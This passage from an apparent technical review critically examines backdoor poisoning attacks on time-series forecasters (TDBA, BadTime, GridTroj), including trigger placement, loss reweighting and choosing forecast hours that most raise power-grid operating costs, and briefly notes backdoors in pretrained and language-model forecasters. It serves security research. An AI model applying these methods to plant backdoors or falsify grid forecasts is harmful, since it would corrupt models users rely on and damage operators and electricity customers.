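Liu and colleagues removed parts of TDBA to see what each contributes. The results for the full attack match those for PEMS03 with Autoformer.

| Version | Target error, reverse | Target error, graph | Side error, reverse | Side error, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 18.25 | 16.94 | 16.25 | 17.40 |
| Without the position code | 35.34 | 30.64 | 18.84 | 26.44 |
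| With a plain error in place of the weighted, split loss | 29.48 | 28.99 | 19.82 | 21.44 |

Removing the code nearly doubles the target error, which is a larger increase than missing timing information should cause. On the same dataset and model, the random trigger had a target error of 25.79 and BackTime 18.28, and neither had any information about the requested offset. A graph generator without the code should be able to do about as well, but its target error was 30.64, and its side error also rose by half. Perhaps the generator trained badly once its input and objective no longer matched, in which case the ablation overstates the value of the code.

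The last row changes two things at once, the weights and the separation of the loss, so it cannot show which of them helps.

A plot of Autoformer's PEMS04 forecasts gives more direct evidence. The attacker requested an offset of 1 at sensors 163 and 168, 3 at sensor 166 and 5 at sensor 164, and each surge appears at the requested position. The plot is a single chosen example. A stronger test would keep the history fixed, change only the requested offset, and measure how often the surge moves with it.

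### One pattern and one domain

TDBA lets the attacker vary the timing of a pattern but not its shape. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that each training run supports only one target pattern, so an attacker who wants a surge on the highway and a dip on the side roads cannot get both from the same poisoned file. They also report that the attack transfers poorly across domains, so an attacker with a generator trained on road traffic would probably need to train a new one to target electricity or weather forecasts.

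## BadTime: long horizons and triggers spread over several variables

BackTime and TDBA attack models that forecast twelve steps ahead. BadTime, the attack by Xiang and colleagues, plants backdoors in long-term forecasters, which predict 96 to 720 steps ahead (720 hourly steps is 30 days). It also splits the trigger across several variables, so less of the trigger appears in the series whose forecast it changes.

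BadTime needs more access than the earlier attacks. Its attacker runs the training, whereas the attacks by Lin and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues only require the attacker to supply data. BadTime's attacker can keep adjusting the trigger while the model learns, but cannot change the architecture. The victim may still fine-tune the finished model on clean data, and with enough data this can remove much of the backdoor.

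### Two effects of a long horizon

The influence of a few readings normally fades over time. If a deviation in a series shrinks by 5% per step, a jump of 100 still makes a difference of 54 after 12 steps, but less than 1 after 96. Many long-horizon forecasters compute all future steps at once, so the effect doesn't have to carry over from one step to the next, but they still learn from clean data that a brief bump today has little effect on next week. A backdoor attack has to train them to respond to one particular bump as if its effect lasted, and the response has to keep its shape for 52 steps in BadTime's default setting and for more than 390 at the longest horizon.

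The poisoned values are also a small part of the training loss. On ETTh1, a dataset of electrical transformer readings with seven variables, BadTime by default poisons 10% of the windows and targets one variable, so the target's forecasts in poisoned windows are one in 70 of the values that the loss averages. On the Electricity dataset, which has 321 variables, they are one in 3,210.

An unpoisoned TimesNet on ETTh1 has a clean error of 0.424, and its forecasts for the target differ from the altered future by 0.781. Errors in this section are in standard deviations of each variable, the usual scale for these benchmarks. Learning the backdoor perfectly could lower the model's average training error by at most about 0.781/70, or 0.011. Because this gain is so small, ordinary training may not learn the backdoor, especially if doing so makes clean forecasts slightly worse.

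### Windows like and unlike the pattern

BadTime first selects which windows to poison. For every training window, it measures the Euclidean distance between the target pattern and the true readings the pattern would replace. It then takes some of the windows with the smallest distances and some with the largest.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to forecast a hump in electricity load. If the attacker poisoned only windows already followed by a similar hump, most of those windows might start early in the morning, and the model could then forecast the hump from the time of day without using the trigger. If the attacker poisoned only windows followed by a night-time dip, the model might learn that falling evening load leads to a hump, which would also spoil its clean forecasts. When the attacker poisons both kinds, the same hump follows opposite histories, and the trigger is the main thing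 they have in common.

Xiang and colleagues tested several mixtures on ETTh1 with TimesNet, using three random seeds for each.

| Share of windows that resemble the pattern | Target error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 ± 0.030 |
| 25% | 0.307 ± 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.300 ± 0.018 |
| 75% | 0.317 ± 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.372 ± 0.007 |
| Windows chosen at random | 0.408 ± 0.008 |

An even mixture did best, although its lead over the 25% and 75% mixtures is within the spread between seeds. Random windows did worse than either kind of window alone, which is harder to explain. Like the windows in a mixture, they have no common feature apart from the trigger, so by the argument above they should have worked about as well. Windows far from the pattern may help because they produce large errors and so large updates to the model, but that would not explain why windows close to the pattern also beat random ones.

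### Where the fragments go

By default, BadTime puts a 14-step fragment in each of two variables, so a triggered history contains 28 false readings. It chooses the variables using a graph attention network, which assigns a weight to each variable's influence on every other. BadTime adds up each variable's weights towards the targets and selects the variables with the highest totals.

It then chooses a position for each fragment from the past relation between the poisoned variable and the target. For poisoned variable $i$ and a set $S$ of target variables, the lag is

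$$\delta_i=\arg\max_{\delta}\sum_{j\in S}\mathrm{Corr}\big(x_i[t-\delta],\,x_j[t]\big),$$

the delay at which earlier values of $i$ correlate most strongly with the targets. Number the 96 steps of the history from 0 to 95, so that the forecast starts at step 96. If the lag is 20, the fragment starts at step 76 and fills steps 76 to 89. Each of its readings is 20 steps ahead of one of the forecast's first fourteen steps, 96 to 109. Six true readings separate the fragment from the forecast. A fragment with a lag of 40 in another variable would fill steps 56 to 69.

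The idea is to use a delay at which the model already uses one variable to help predict another. This covers only 14 of the 52 pattern steps, since the other 38 have no false reading 20 steps earlier.

Fixed positions also make the attack harder to use on live data. With hourly readings, the attacker in the example has to falsify one variable from 20 hours to 7 hours before the forecast. When the model makes its next forecast an hour later, the same fragment has moved to steps 75–88. Every poisoned training window had it at steps 76–89, so the backdoor might work for a single forecast and then fail. Xiang and colleagues report no test with a shifted trigger.

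BadTime initializes the trigger with real data. It finds the training window whose future is closest to the pattern and copies that window's readings from the poisoned variables at the chosen lags. Because these readings preceded a future similar to the pattern, they may already push the model's forecast toward it.

The attacker then trains the model for some epochs with the trigger fixed, freezes the model, adjusts the trigger to bring the model's forecasts closer to the pattern, and repeats the cycle. Penalties discourage sudden jumps within a fragment and values outside the variable's historical range. On one H100 processor, the trigger updates and other extra work raised the time per epoch from 6.1 to 10.7 seconds on ETTh1 and from 139 to 391 seconds on Electricity. This slows only the attacker's training, and the finished model runs as fast as a clean one.

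### A loss in three parts

To stop the clean data from swamping the backdoor, BadTime divides the training loss into three groups:

$$L=\alpha_1L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha_2L_{\text{target}}+\alpha_3L_{\text{other}}.$$

The term $L_{\text{clean}}$ measures error on all variables in clean windows. In poisoned windows, $L_{\text{target}}$ compares the target's forecast with the altered future, and $L_{\text{other}}$ compares the remaining forecasts with the truth. Each term is the sum of the squared error and the absolute error.

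Each term is an average over its own group, so its influence depends on its weight $\alpha$, not the number of values in the group. For ETTh1 with TimesNet, the target term's default weight $\alpha_2$ is 0.4. If the other two weights were 1, the target term would carry 0.4/2.4, or 17%, of the total weight, compared with 1.4% under a single average over all values.

This remedy could make the target's forecasts worse on clean inputs. The target is only one of seven variables in the clean term, so with $\alpha_1=1$ its clean forecasts would have a weight of about 0.14, compared with 0.4 for its poisoned ones. A model that could not recognise the trigger would then reduce its loss by moving the target's forecast towards the pattern on every input. The reweighting therefore works only if the trigger is easy to recognise.

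Xiang and colleagues strike this balance by tuning $\alpha_2$ and the matching weight in the trigger's own loss for each combination of dataset and model, until the attack is strong and clean forecasts remain good. This requires running the training, so an attacker who only supplies data cannot do it.

### Results on 42 combinations

The main experiment covers seven datasets and six models, with each model forecasting 96 steps from the previous 96. BadTime had a lower target error than BackTime in all 42 combinations. The table gives averages over the seven datasets.

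| Victim model | No attack | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoformer | 0.744 | 0.760 | 0.400 |
| Mamba | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.332 |
| TimesNet | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.265 |
| iTransformer | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.189 |
| TSMixer | 0.788 | 0.609 | 0.304 |
| TimeMixer | 0.700 | 0.565 | 0.237 |
| All models | 0.725 | 0.673 | 0.288 |

BadTime's distance of 0.288 is 57% lower than BackTime's 0.673, but BackTime is a weak baseline here. On three of the six models, it brought the forecasts no closer to the pattern than those of an unpoisoned model. BadTime reduced the distance by 60% compared with no attack, which is the more informative comparison.

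BackTime was also built for an attacker who cannot control training, so BadTime's lead comes from both a better design and greater access. The experiments do not show how well BadTime's choice of variables and lags would work if the attacker could only poison the data.

Clean error rose by an average of only 0.7%, and side error by 0.9%. The average rise in clean error was this small partly because TSMixer's clean error fell from 0.458 to 0.436, mostly due to large drops on two datasets where the unpoisoned version had done badly. Across the other five models, clean error rose by about 2%. One of the largest relative increases was on Electricity, where iTransformer's clean error rose 16%, from 0.245 to 0.283.

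### From 96 to 720 steps

To test longer horizons, Xiang and colleagues attacked TimesNet on ETTh1 and lengthened the pattern in proportion to the forecast. These are the target errors.

| Horizon | No attack | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

The attack weakened between 96 and 192 steps, then barely changed from 192 to 720, although the horizon almost quadrupled. If the trigger's influence faded with distance, the error should have kept rising towards its level without an attack. At 720 steps, 28 false readings still shaped a pattern that lasted more than two weeks. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between the three longer horizons mean little.

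All these errors are measured over the target's whole forecast, so they include ordinary forecasting error from the steps after the pattern. The published figures allow a rough estimate of this ordinary error. The unpoisoned TimesNet has an average error of 0.424 over all seven variables and 0.432 over the six that the attack does not target, so its error on the target is 7 × 0.424 − 6 × 0.432 = 0.376.

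If the last 44 steps of a triggered forecast also have an error of 0.376, they account for 0.17 of the average error of 0.336. The error within the pattern is then about 0.30, compared with 1.12 for the unpoisoned model. The same calculation for 720 steps gives about 0.6, compared with 1.4. The trigger therefore seems to reduce the error within the pattern by roughly 73% at the short horizon and 58% at the long one. The whole-window figures, 57% and 47%, understate its effect.

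None of this shows which of the two horizon effects matters more. BackTime already fails on this model at 96 steps, and Xiang and colleagues do not report its results between 12 and 96 steps, where the failure must begin. A short trigger may have lost its influence by 96 steps, or the poisoned values may have become too rare for ordinary training to learn from.

### Less poison, other shapes and more targets

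BadTime still works on ETTh1 when the attacker poisons 1% of the training windows, or about 84 of 8,449. Many of these probably overlap, because a window that resembles the pattern usually has neighbours that resemble it too. The model may therefore learn the backdoor from a small number of separate episodes. The attack also works with a shorter trigger, whose total length is 10% of the history.

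The shape makes a modest difference to the target error, which is 0.336 for a hump, 0.375 for an upward trend and 0.378 for an up-and-down movement.

The attack appears to weaken steadily as the number of target variables grows, with results rising from 0.336 for one target to 0.430 for two and 0.512 for five. However, only the one-target result seems to come from a new run. It was 0.376 in an earlier version of the paper, while the results for two to five targets are identical in both versions. The increase from one target to two may therefore be 0.054 instead of 0.094.

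### What each design contributes

Xiang and colleagues removed one design at a time on ETTh1 with TimesNet and trained each version three times. The last column gives the clean error of the target variable alone, estimated with the calculation used above, which assumes that the trigger leaves the errors of the other six variables unchanged.

| Version | Target error | Clean error | Side error | Target's own clean error (estimate) |
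|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.312 ± 0.026 | 0.437 | 0.445 | 0.39 |
| Random windows | 0.408 ± 0.008 | 0.433 | 0.429 | 0.46 |
| Random positions | 0.435 ± 0.036 | 0.427 | 0.425 | 0.44 |
| Fragments at the end of the history | 0.445 ± 0.032 | 0.434 | 0.426 | 0.48 |
| Copied trigger, never adjusted | 0.502 ± 0.009 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.43 |
| Random trigger, never adjusted | 0.525 ± 0.018 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.80 |
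| Plain loss | 0.561 ± 0.042 | 0.468 | 0.476 | 0.42 |
| Random variables | 0.589 ± 0.092 | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.55 |
| No attack | 0.781 | 0.424 | 0.432 | 0.38 |

Removing any component raises the target error by at least 31%. The choice of variables matters most, followed by the three-part loss and the adjustment of the trigger during training.

The two triggers that the attacker never adjusts have similar target errors, which suggests that copying real data adds little to the attack's strength. But the copied trigger does far less harm to clean forecasts than the random trigger, which roughly doubles the target's clean error. The three-part loss carries this risk because it weights poisoned examples heavily. The model has trouble recognising the trigger, so those examples distort its forecasts even when no trigger is present.

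A target error of 0.525 therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the trigger. Isolating the trigger's effect would require measuring how far the poisoned model's forecasts lie from the pattern when it is given clean histories, which the paper does not report. For the full attack, the target's clean error is close to that of the unpoisoned model, so this problem hardly affects the main result.

The result with the plain loss only partly fits Xiang and colleagues' explanation that clean windows dominate training and the model never learns the link. If that were the full explanation, clean forecasts should be at least as good as in the full attack, but the clean error rose to 0.468. This version also replaced the loss that shapes the trigger, so it may have failed for more than one reason.

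The benefit of the chosen lags rose from about 5% in the earlier version of the paper to about 30% in the latest. In the earlier version, the target error was 0.376 for the full attack, 0.397 with the fragments placed at random, and 0.393 with them placed at the end of the history. These were single figures reported without a spread. The new runs are better evidence because they use three seeds, but the size of the change suggests that the benefit depends heavily on details of the implementation.

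### Does the trigger work from outside the target variable?

Xiang and colleagues give two reasons for spreading the trigger over several variables. One is that an operator who sees a strange forecast will first check the history of the same variable. This reason applies only if the trigger stays out of the target variable's own history. The other is that short fragments in several series are harder to spot than a long trigger in one, which holds whichever variables carry the fragments.

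The target variable's history usually contains part of the trigger, because the two variables that BadTime selects usually include the target. The paper's example plots, which show only the target variable, include this part of the trigger. An operator who inspected that history would find 14 false readings, compared with 28 if the trigger were confined to the target.

Poisoning a second variable does not clearly strengthen the attack either. The target error fell from 0.363 with one poisoned variable to 0.336 with two, but both figures come from single runs, and the difference of 0.027 is about the size of the spread between seeds. With three, four and five poisoned variables, the error rose to 0.401, 0.440 and 0.448. The total length of the trigger stayed the same, so five variables carried only about five false readings each. Short fragments may be hard to learn wherever they are, and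 this test cannot separate the effect of their length from that of their location.

An experiment by another group supports this. *Mind the Intention* tested BadTime on power-grid data with a 96-step horizon, mainly using PatchTST as the victim model, and found that it disrupted grid operation more than BackTime did. PatchTST cannot carry a signal between variables, so the trigger's effect on that model must have come from fragments in the affected variables themselves.

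The best evidence that a trigger can work outside the target variable is indirect and comes from the version of the attack with randomly chosen variables. If the draw covers all seven variables, two random picks both miss the target five times out of seven, so most of these runs probably had the whole trigger in other variables. Their average target error was 0.589, compared with 0.312 for the full attack and 0.781 for an unpoisoned model. Given the reported spread, none of the three runs can have been below 0.46 or above 0.72. This suggests that a trigger mostly outside the target can work, but only weakly.

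Even this may overstate the effect. The target's own clean error in these runs was roughly 0.55, compared with 0.38 without an attack, though the estimate is imprecise because the runs varied widely. The model may have shifted its forecasts towards the pattern on all inputs, which would lower the target error even without the trigger.

The same comparison is the main support for choosing variables by attention, but how this method works is unclear. A graph attention network's weights measure influence only after the network has learned to predict something. Without any training, the scores would come from random parameters. Xiang and colleagues describe a single forward pass and mention no training step or objective for this network. All the preparation before backdoor training took about 1.3 seconds, both for the seven variables of ETTh1 and for the 321 of Electricity, which leaves time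 for a brief training run at most.

The scoring formula in the earlier version is also doubtful. It ranks a candidate $j$ for target $i$ by an increasing function of $u_j+w_i$, where $u_j$ depends only on the candidate and $w_i$ only on the target. Since $w_i$ is the same for all candidates, the order depends only on $u_j$, and the same variables come first whichever target the attacker picks. The target would be among them only by coincidence.

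Yet the selection clearly has an effect, because a random ranking would have given results like those for random variables. The code may train the network or score the variables in a way the text omits. Or most of the advantage over random choice may come from putting a fragment in the target's own history, in which case attention would add little.

A direct test would exclude the target from the candidates and compare attention-based selection with random selection among the other six variables. None of the published BadTime results come from a test that excludes the target. The test-time attack in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* did exclude it, and damaged the forecast for one electricity customer without altering that customer's history.

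## GridTroj: false forecasts aimed at power-grid decisions

With BackTime, TDBA and BadTime, the attacker picks a simple shape, such as a hump, and succeeds if the forecast follows it closely. GridTroj, which Chen, Xie and colleagues present in *Mind the Intention*, instead searches for the false forecast that would cost a grid operator the most, then trains a model to produce it.

### From a forecast to a day's operation

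Many local distribution networks now contain distributed energy resources, which are small installations such as solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. Solar and wind output depends on the weather, so the operator forecasts it. An optimisation program uses the forecast to plan the next day, and the operator carries out the plan in that day's actual weather. A false forecast does harm at this last stage, because the plan doesn't match the actual solar and wind output.

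The GridTroj team tested three planning tasks:

- *Voltage control* tries to keep voltages within limits while losing little power in the lines. The operator adjusts a transformer and switches capacitors, but only a limited number of times a day.
- *Economic dispatch* looks for the cheapest way to meet demand. The operator can buy power when it is cheap, charge and discharge batteries, and turn solar panels down.
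- *Coordinated optimisation* combines the other two and also schedules the charging of electric vehicles.

In the experiments, the operator cannot revise the on-off and stepwise settings, or the vehicle charging plan, once the day has begun. The team measures damage by the cost gap, which compares the plan's result on the real day with the best possible plan's result. A gap of 0.25 means the plan did 25% worse.

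### Errors that cost nothing

A large forecast error can do less harm than a small one. Suppose a factory needs one megawatt-hour and buys it in the hour with the lowest forecast price. The true prices over three hours are 40, 60 and 80 euros. A forecast of 90, 110 and 130 is wrong by 50 euros in every hour, but the factory still buys in the cheapest hour. A forecast of 70, 60 and 80 is wrong by 10 euros on average, but the factory now pays 60 euros instead of 40.

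Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, found this effect in test-time attacks on forecasts of German electricity prices. One attack made the forecast as wrong as possible, which mostly shifted the whole day's prices up or down. A "mirror" attack was designed to turn the day's price curve upside down. The shifting attack caused two to three times as much forecast error, but the mirror attack cost a simulated factory more money.

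The modeled factory uses a fixed total amount of power each day, so adding the same amount to every hourly price raises the cost of every schedule equally and doesn't change which one is cheapest. At the strongest setting, the mirror attack wiped out the 8.3% that the most flexible factory saved by shifting its production. When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, factories kept about 90% of their savings.

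In research on training forecasters for a particular decision, "regret" is the extra cost of acting on a wrong forecast. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) notes that the model with the lowest prediction error is not generally the one with the lowest regret. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) trains better forecasters by filtering out the part of the error that has no effect on the decision. GridTroj's attacker instead wants an error with as little of that harmless part as possible.

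The damage a forecast error does also depends on how much spare capacity the operator has. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated the staged return of power after a blackout and altered the weather data behind the load forecasts. In one section of the network, the forecast missed the true load by 21 kilowatts in the first stage, and the local generators absorbed the difference. In the second stage, it missed by 22 kilowatts out of 2,844, and the stage failed because the generators could not absorb the error. Altering as few as four weather values could cause this failure and leave 81% of that section's load without power.

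In the simulation, the attack was the only source of forecast error. Real load forecasts are often off by more than 1% even without an attack, so the same plan could have failed anyway.

### Designing the false forecast

GridTroj first finds the hours in which a false forecast does most damage. The forecast covers 96 quarter-hours, or one day. GridTroj divides it into segments, scales one segment at a time by up to 30%, and selects the start $s$ that solves

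$$\max_s\ J\big((1+\lambda)\hat Y_s\big)-J\big(\hat Y_s\big).$$

Here $\hat Y_s$ is the forecast for the segment and $\lambda$ is the scaling. For the formula to work, $J$ must be the cost of carrying out the resulting plan on the real day, not the cost the program expects, because a forecast of extra solar power would lower the expected cost.

Raising the solar forecast did more damage than lowering it. If less solar power arrives than expected, the operator has to find the rest at short notice, whereas a surplus can be used or turned down. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a similar asymmetry for demand forecasts. A forecast that is too high wastes money on unneeded generators, but one that is too low at a peak can leave too few generators running and force the operator to cut customers off.

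GridTroj then chooses the shape of the false forecast by searching the historical data for stretches that would do great damage if they replaced the current forecast. It keeps the few most damaging and adjusts them, within a set limit and under physical constraints, to make them more harmful. A shape taken from real data is also more plausible than a hand-drawn hump, which can show solar output at night.

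The attacker has to decide which of the data's seven variables to falsify. GridTroj starts with the most damaging one and then repeatedly adds whichever variable raises the damage most. On the coordinated task, the cost gap grew from 0.224 with one variable to 0.251 with two and 0.278 with three, and a fourth added nothing. Ranking the variables separately and taking the top ones gave only 0.255. Separate rankings can miss overlap between variables. If two solar plants cause the same evening shortage, for example, falsifying the second adds little.

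These searches do not find the worst possible forecast. GridTroj only tries a range of settings, on the grounds that the model would not reproduce a perfect target exactly anyway.

### Planting the backdoor

To decide where to put the triggers, GridTroj trains a clean forecaster and measures how much attention the model gives each part of the history when predicting the target hours. It places a trigger at the highest attention peak and at any lesser peaks that are high enough. Because power data repeat daily, the number of triggers usually matches the number of days in the history.

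With three days of history, the gap on the coordinated task rose from 0.235 with one trigger to 0.278 with three. With seven days, it levelled off at about 0.277 after four triggers. Someone attacking a live system would therefore have to tamper with readings on several days to get the full effect. The timing is easier than with BadTime if the operator makes one forecast a day at a fixed hour, because the attacker knows in advance where each trigger must go.

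Like BadTime, GridTroj poisons equal numbers of training windows that are similar and dissimilar to the target, but it measures similarity by the windows' effect on the operator's costs. It uses BackTime's trigger generator and adds a position code like TDBA's.

GridTroj then trains the forecaster and the generator in turn, as BackTime does, but adds an unusual term to the generator's loss because the forecaster will seldom match the target exactly and some misses weaken the attack more than others. If the target is a false surplus of solar power in the late afternoon, a forecast that is slightly low at that time may do much less damage, while an equal miss in the morning may make no difference.

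Solving the operator's planning problem for every miss during training would be slow, so the team distorts the target in many ways beforehand, calculates how each distortion changes the damage, and trains a small neural network to predict the change. The generator uses this network to avoid misses that would weaken the attack. The loss term has a low weight and applies only in the last quarter of training, since a larger weight sometimes made training unstable.

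### Results on four test networks

The experiments use four standard IEEE grid models, with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses (connection points). The main tests use PatchTST as the forecaster, and each result is an average over 200 scenarios. The table gives the cost gap averaged over the four grids. CODP and COAA are older attacks that also target cost. CODP poisons the training data, while COAA attacks at test time.

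| Task | No attack | COAA | CODP | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.462 | 0.599 | 0.873 |
| Economic dispatch | 0.013 | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.185 |
| Coordinated optimisation | 0.031 | 0.140 | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.199 | 0.278 |

GridTroj has the largest gap on every task and on each network separately. Excluding the gap that exists without an attack, it does 56% more damage than BadTime on voltage control, 26% more on economic dispatch and 47% more on the coordinated task.

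The voltage-control objective combines lost power with penalties for voltages outside the limits, and its size depends on how heavily the penalties are weighted. The figure of 0.873 therefore does not mean that the operator's bill rises by 87%. The economic dispatch objective is closest to a real bill, and its gap rises from 1.3% to 18.5%.

Voltages more than 5% from the nominal value also became more than three times as common on each task, though they remained rare. Their share rose from 0.12% to 0.80% on voltage control, compared with 0.58% under BadTime. It rose from 0.07% to 0.28% on economic dispatch and from 0.14% to 0.48% on the coordinated task.

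The paper also reports damage per unit of forecast deviation, which allows a rough check of its thesis. Dividing the gap by this figure gives an implied deviation on voltage control of 0.169 for GridTroj, 0.175 for BackTime and 0.178 for BadTime. On the other two tasks, the implied deviations of the three backdoors are also within about 8% of one another. GridTroj therefore distorts the forecast about as much as the other two but causes more damage. This supports the claim that the placement and shape of an error matter, but it is a weaker result than showing that a small error does more damage than a large one.

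Removing parts of GridTroj shows where the extra damage comes from.

| Version | Voltage control | Economic dispatch | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.873 | 0.185 | 0.278 |
| Without the choice of hours | 0.677 | 0.152 | 0.219 |
| Without the damaging shape | 0.740 | 0.165 | 0.231 |
| Without the choice of variables | 0.829 | 0.170 | 0.240 |
| Without the choice of trigger positions and training windows | 0.727 | 0.166 | 0.226 |
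| Without all four choices | 0.522 | 0.136 | 0.177 |
| Without the position code | 0.762 | 0.173 | 0.258 |
| Without the cost-aware loss | 0.705 | 0.164 | 0.255 |

The choice of hours matters most. BackTime and BadTime put their pattern at the start of the forecast, which is a poor time to falsify solar output if the forecast starts at midnight. With all four choices removed, GridTroj does slightly better than BackTime and worse than BadTime on every task, so its advantage depends more on knowing what to falsify and when than on a better way of planting a backdoor. Aiming BadTime at the costly hours might remove much of that advantage, but the team did not test this.

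### One day on the 33-bus network

A case study follows a single false forecast through the coordinated task. The backdoored model overestimates solar output, so the plan stores too little energy in the batteries before the evening, when many vehicles arrive for fast charging. The batteries run short, the operator has to buy power at peak prices, and the network reduces or interrupts charging.

In this version the operator can limit vehicle charging at any time, so the damage consists of higher costs and dissatisfied drivers. For a network that cannot limit charging, the solver found no way to run the system within its limits. This suggests a serious failure, but the study did not simulate what would happen next, such as equipment shutting down.

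GridTroj's largest reported cost gap was in the voltage task, but the case study does not show how the attack caused it. The main controls in that task are the transformer and capacitor settings, which did not change in the case study.

### What access the attacker needs

*Mind the Intention* describes a black-box attacker who can see the inputs and outputs of the forecaster and the planning program but knows nothing about the model's design or training. The method does not fit this description easily, because its training procedure updates the forecaster's weights, puts more emphasis on poisoned examples the model has not yet learned, and produces a backdoored model along with the poisoned data.

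An attacker who delivers that finished model is a supplier with full control over training, as in BadTime. An attacker who only supplies data would have to use the forecaster as a surrogate and hope that the victim's own model learns the same backdoor from the poisoned data. The paper describes no experiment that tests this by training a separate victim model on that data in the ordinary way. It reports results for several types of forecaster, but the attack was trained directly with each one. It also gives no overall poisoning rate, so readers cannot tell how much of a data file the attacker would have to alter.

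Access to the operator's planning program is a strong assumption too. To measure damage, the attacker has to run the program many times, either by querying it or by rebuilding it from the network layout, prices and equipment limits. An employee or software supplier might be able to do this, but an outsider who has broken into a few solar inverters probably could not.

The appendix assumes that a separate vendor manages each data stream or forecasting model and cannot see the others' data. But the full attack falsifies three variables, and its trigger generator combines readings from several variables. A vendor with only one stream would be closer to the one-variable version. That version's gap on the coordinated task is 0.224, still above BadTime's 0.199.

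Because PatchTST processes each series separately, the main results provide no evidence that a trigger in a wind series could distort a solar forecast. For this model, GridTroj's choice of variables determines only which forecasts the attack falsifies.

PatchTST also showed the highest and most consistent damage per unit of deviation among the forecasters tested. The paper concludes that better forecasters make the attack stronger. Another possible reason is that PatchTST forecasts each variable separately, so readings from other variables do not dilute the trigger.

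### The older cost-oriented attacks

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) had already targeted cost instead of forecast error in *Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting*. They attacked forecasts of inertia in Great Britain's power system, trying to raise operating costs substantially while changing the forecast as little as possible. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning, which slows changes in frequency when supply and demand diverge. GridTroj takes its method of testing one segment at a time from this work, and its team cites the paper as the source of both CODP and COAA.

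The comparison with these attacks is hard to interpret because the GridTroj team ran CODP on linear regression and COAA on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. On the 33-bus network, CODP's forecasts on clean inputs had an average error of 0.271, compared with 0.163 for an unpoisoned PatchTST. Part of CODP's cost gap therefore probably comes from poor forecasting, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. But linear regression also limits what poisoning can achieve, because it cannot learn to ignore small readings and respond sharply to a particular pattern. The paper gives the gap without an attack only for PatchTST, so readers cannot separate these effects.

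For the same reason, the results do not support the paper's broader conclusion that backdoors generally do more damage than test-time attacks. A fair comparison would use a cost-oriented test-time attack on PatchTST that can change as many readings as GridTroj's trigger does.

### Other attacks on energy forecasts

Most published attacks on energy forecasts act at test time. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) altered the inputs of load forecasts without knowing the model. In a simulated 14-bus system, decisions based on the altered forecasts often forced the operator to cut off some demand. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) studies attacks that push a wind forecast towards a chosen result, and notes that these forecasts often rely on public weather data that hackers could corrupt.

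Poisoning attacks on energy forecasts also predate GridTroj. In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) studied attacks on models that forecast electricity demand, including multiple linear regression. *Integrating data intrusion defense strategy* reports that poisoned training data spoiled short-term solar forecasts even when the victim screened the data for outliers. Neither attack has a trigger, so the attacker cannot choose when the model fails.

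GridTroj seems to be the first attack to plant a backdoor in a forecaster and follow the false forecast through to the operation of a distribution network. The paper's claim to identify the backdoor threat in power system operation for the first time is too broad, because earlier work had attacked models that diagnose the state of the grid. Bai, Wang and Li (2022), in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, planted a backdoor in a model that locates faulty lines in a simulated 68-bus system. Cui, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *The Poisoning Attack and Detection Shemes for AI Algorithms in Power Systems*, planted one in a model that assesses whether a grid will remain stable after a disturbance, and designed their trigger around how hard each part of the grid is to break into.

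*Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on forecasts. It used data from 20 Australian homes, which were paired to train shared models through federated learning. One home in each pair acted as the attacker, distorting its own training inputs between 10:30 and 12:30 to raise the forecast error at that time of day.

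During those two hours, the honest homes' error rose by 48% for solar forecasts but only 9% for load forecasts. The damage may have spread more easily in solar forecasts because solar output follows a similar curve at every home. These increases came from groups of two homes, in which the attacker supplied half of the shared model. In groups of five, the error in solar forecasts rose by about 14%. Retraining the shared model on an honest home's own data removed the effect.

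Sievers and colleagues call this attack a backdoor, but its trigger is the time of day. The attacker therefore doesn't need to tamper with live readings, but also cannot turn the effect on one day and off the next. The attack increases forecast error without steering the forecast towards a chosen shape. It also affected forecasts outside the chosen hours, raising solar error during the rest of the day by 25%.

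## Backdoors in pretrained forecasting models

In the attacks described so far, the victim or a hired supplier trains a forecaster from scratch on one dataset. Many users now instead download a model that its developer has already trained on a large collection of unrelated series, give it the recent history of their own series, and use the forecast it produces. This is called zero-shot use when the model is not trained further on the user's data.

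A single backdoored pretrained forecasting model could reach many users at once. However, nobody seems to have published a backdoor planted in such a model's pretraining data or publicly released weights. The closest published test uses language models that learn to forecast from poisoned traffic data.

### Models trained on series and models trained on text

The best-known models pretrained on time series include TimesFM from Google, Chronos from Amazon, Moirai from Salesforce, and Time-MoE. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports that TimesFM was trained on 100 billion time points, and *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) gives 27 billion for Moirai. The 2026 model Timer-S1 was trained on more than a trillion, according to the survey *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*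 (2026). The networks can be small, and *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (2025) lists a version of Chronos with 8 million parameters and a version of TimesFM with 500 million.

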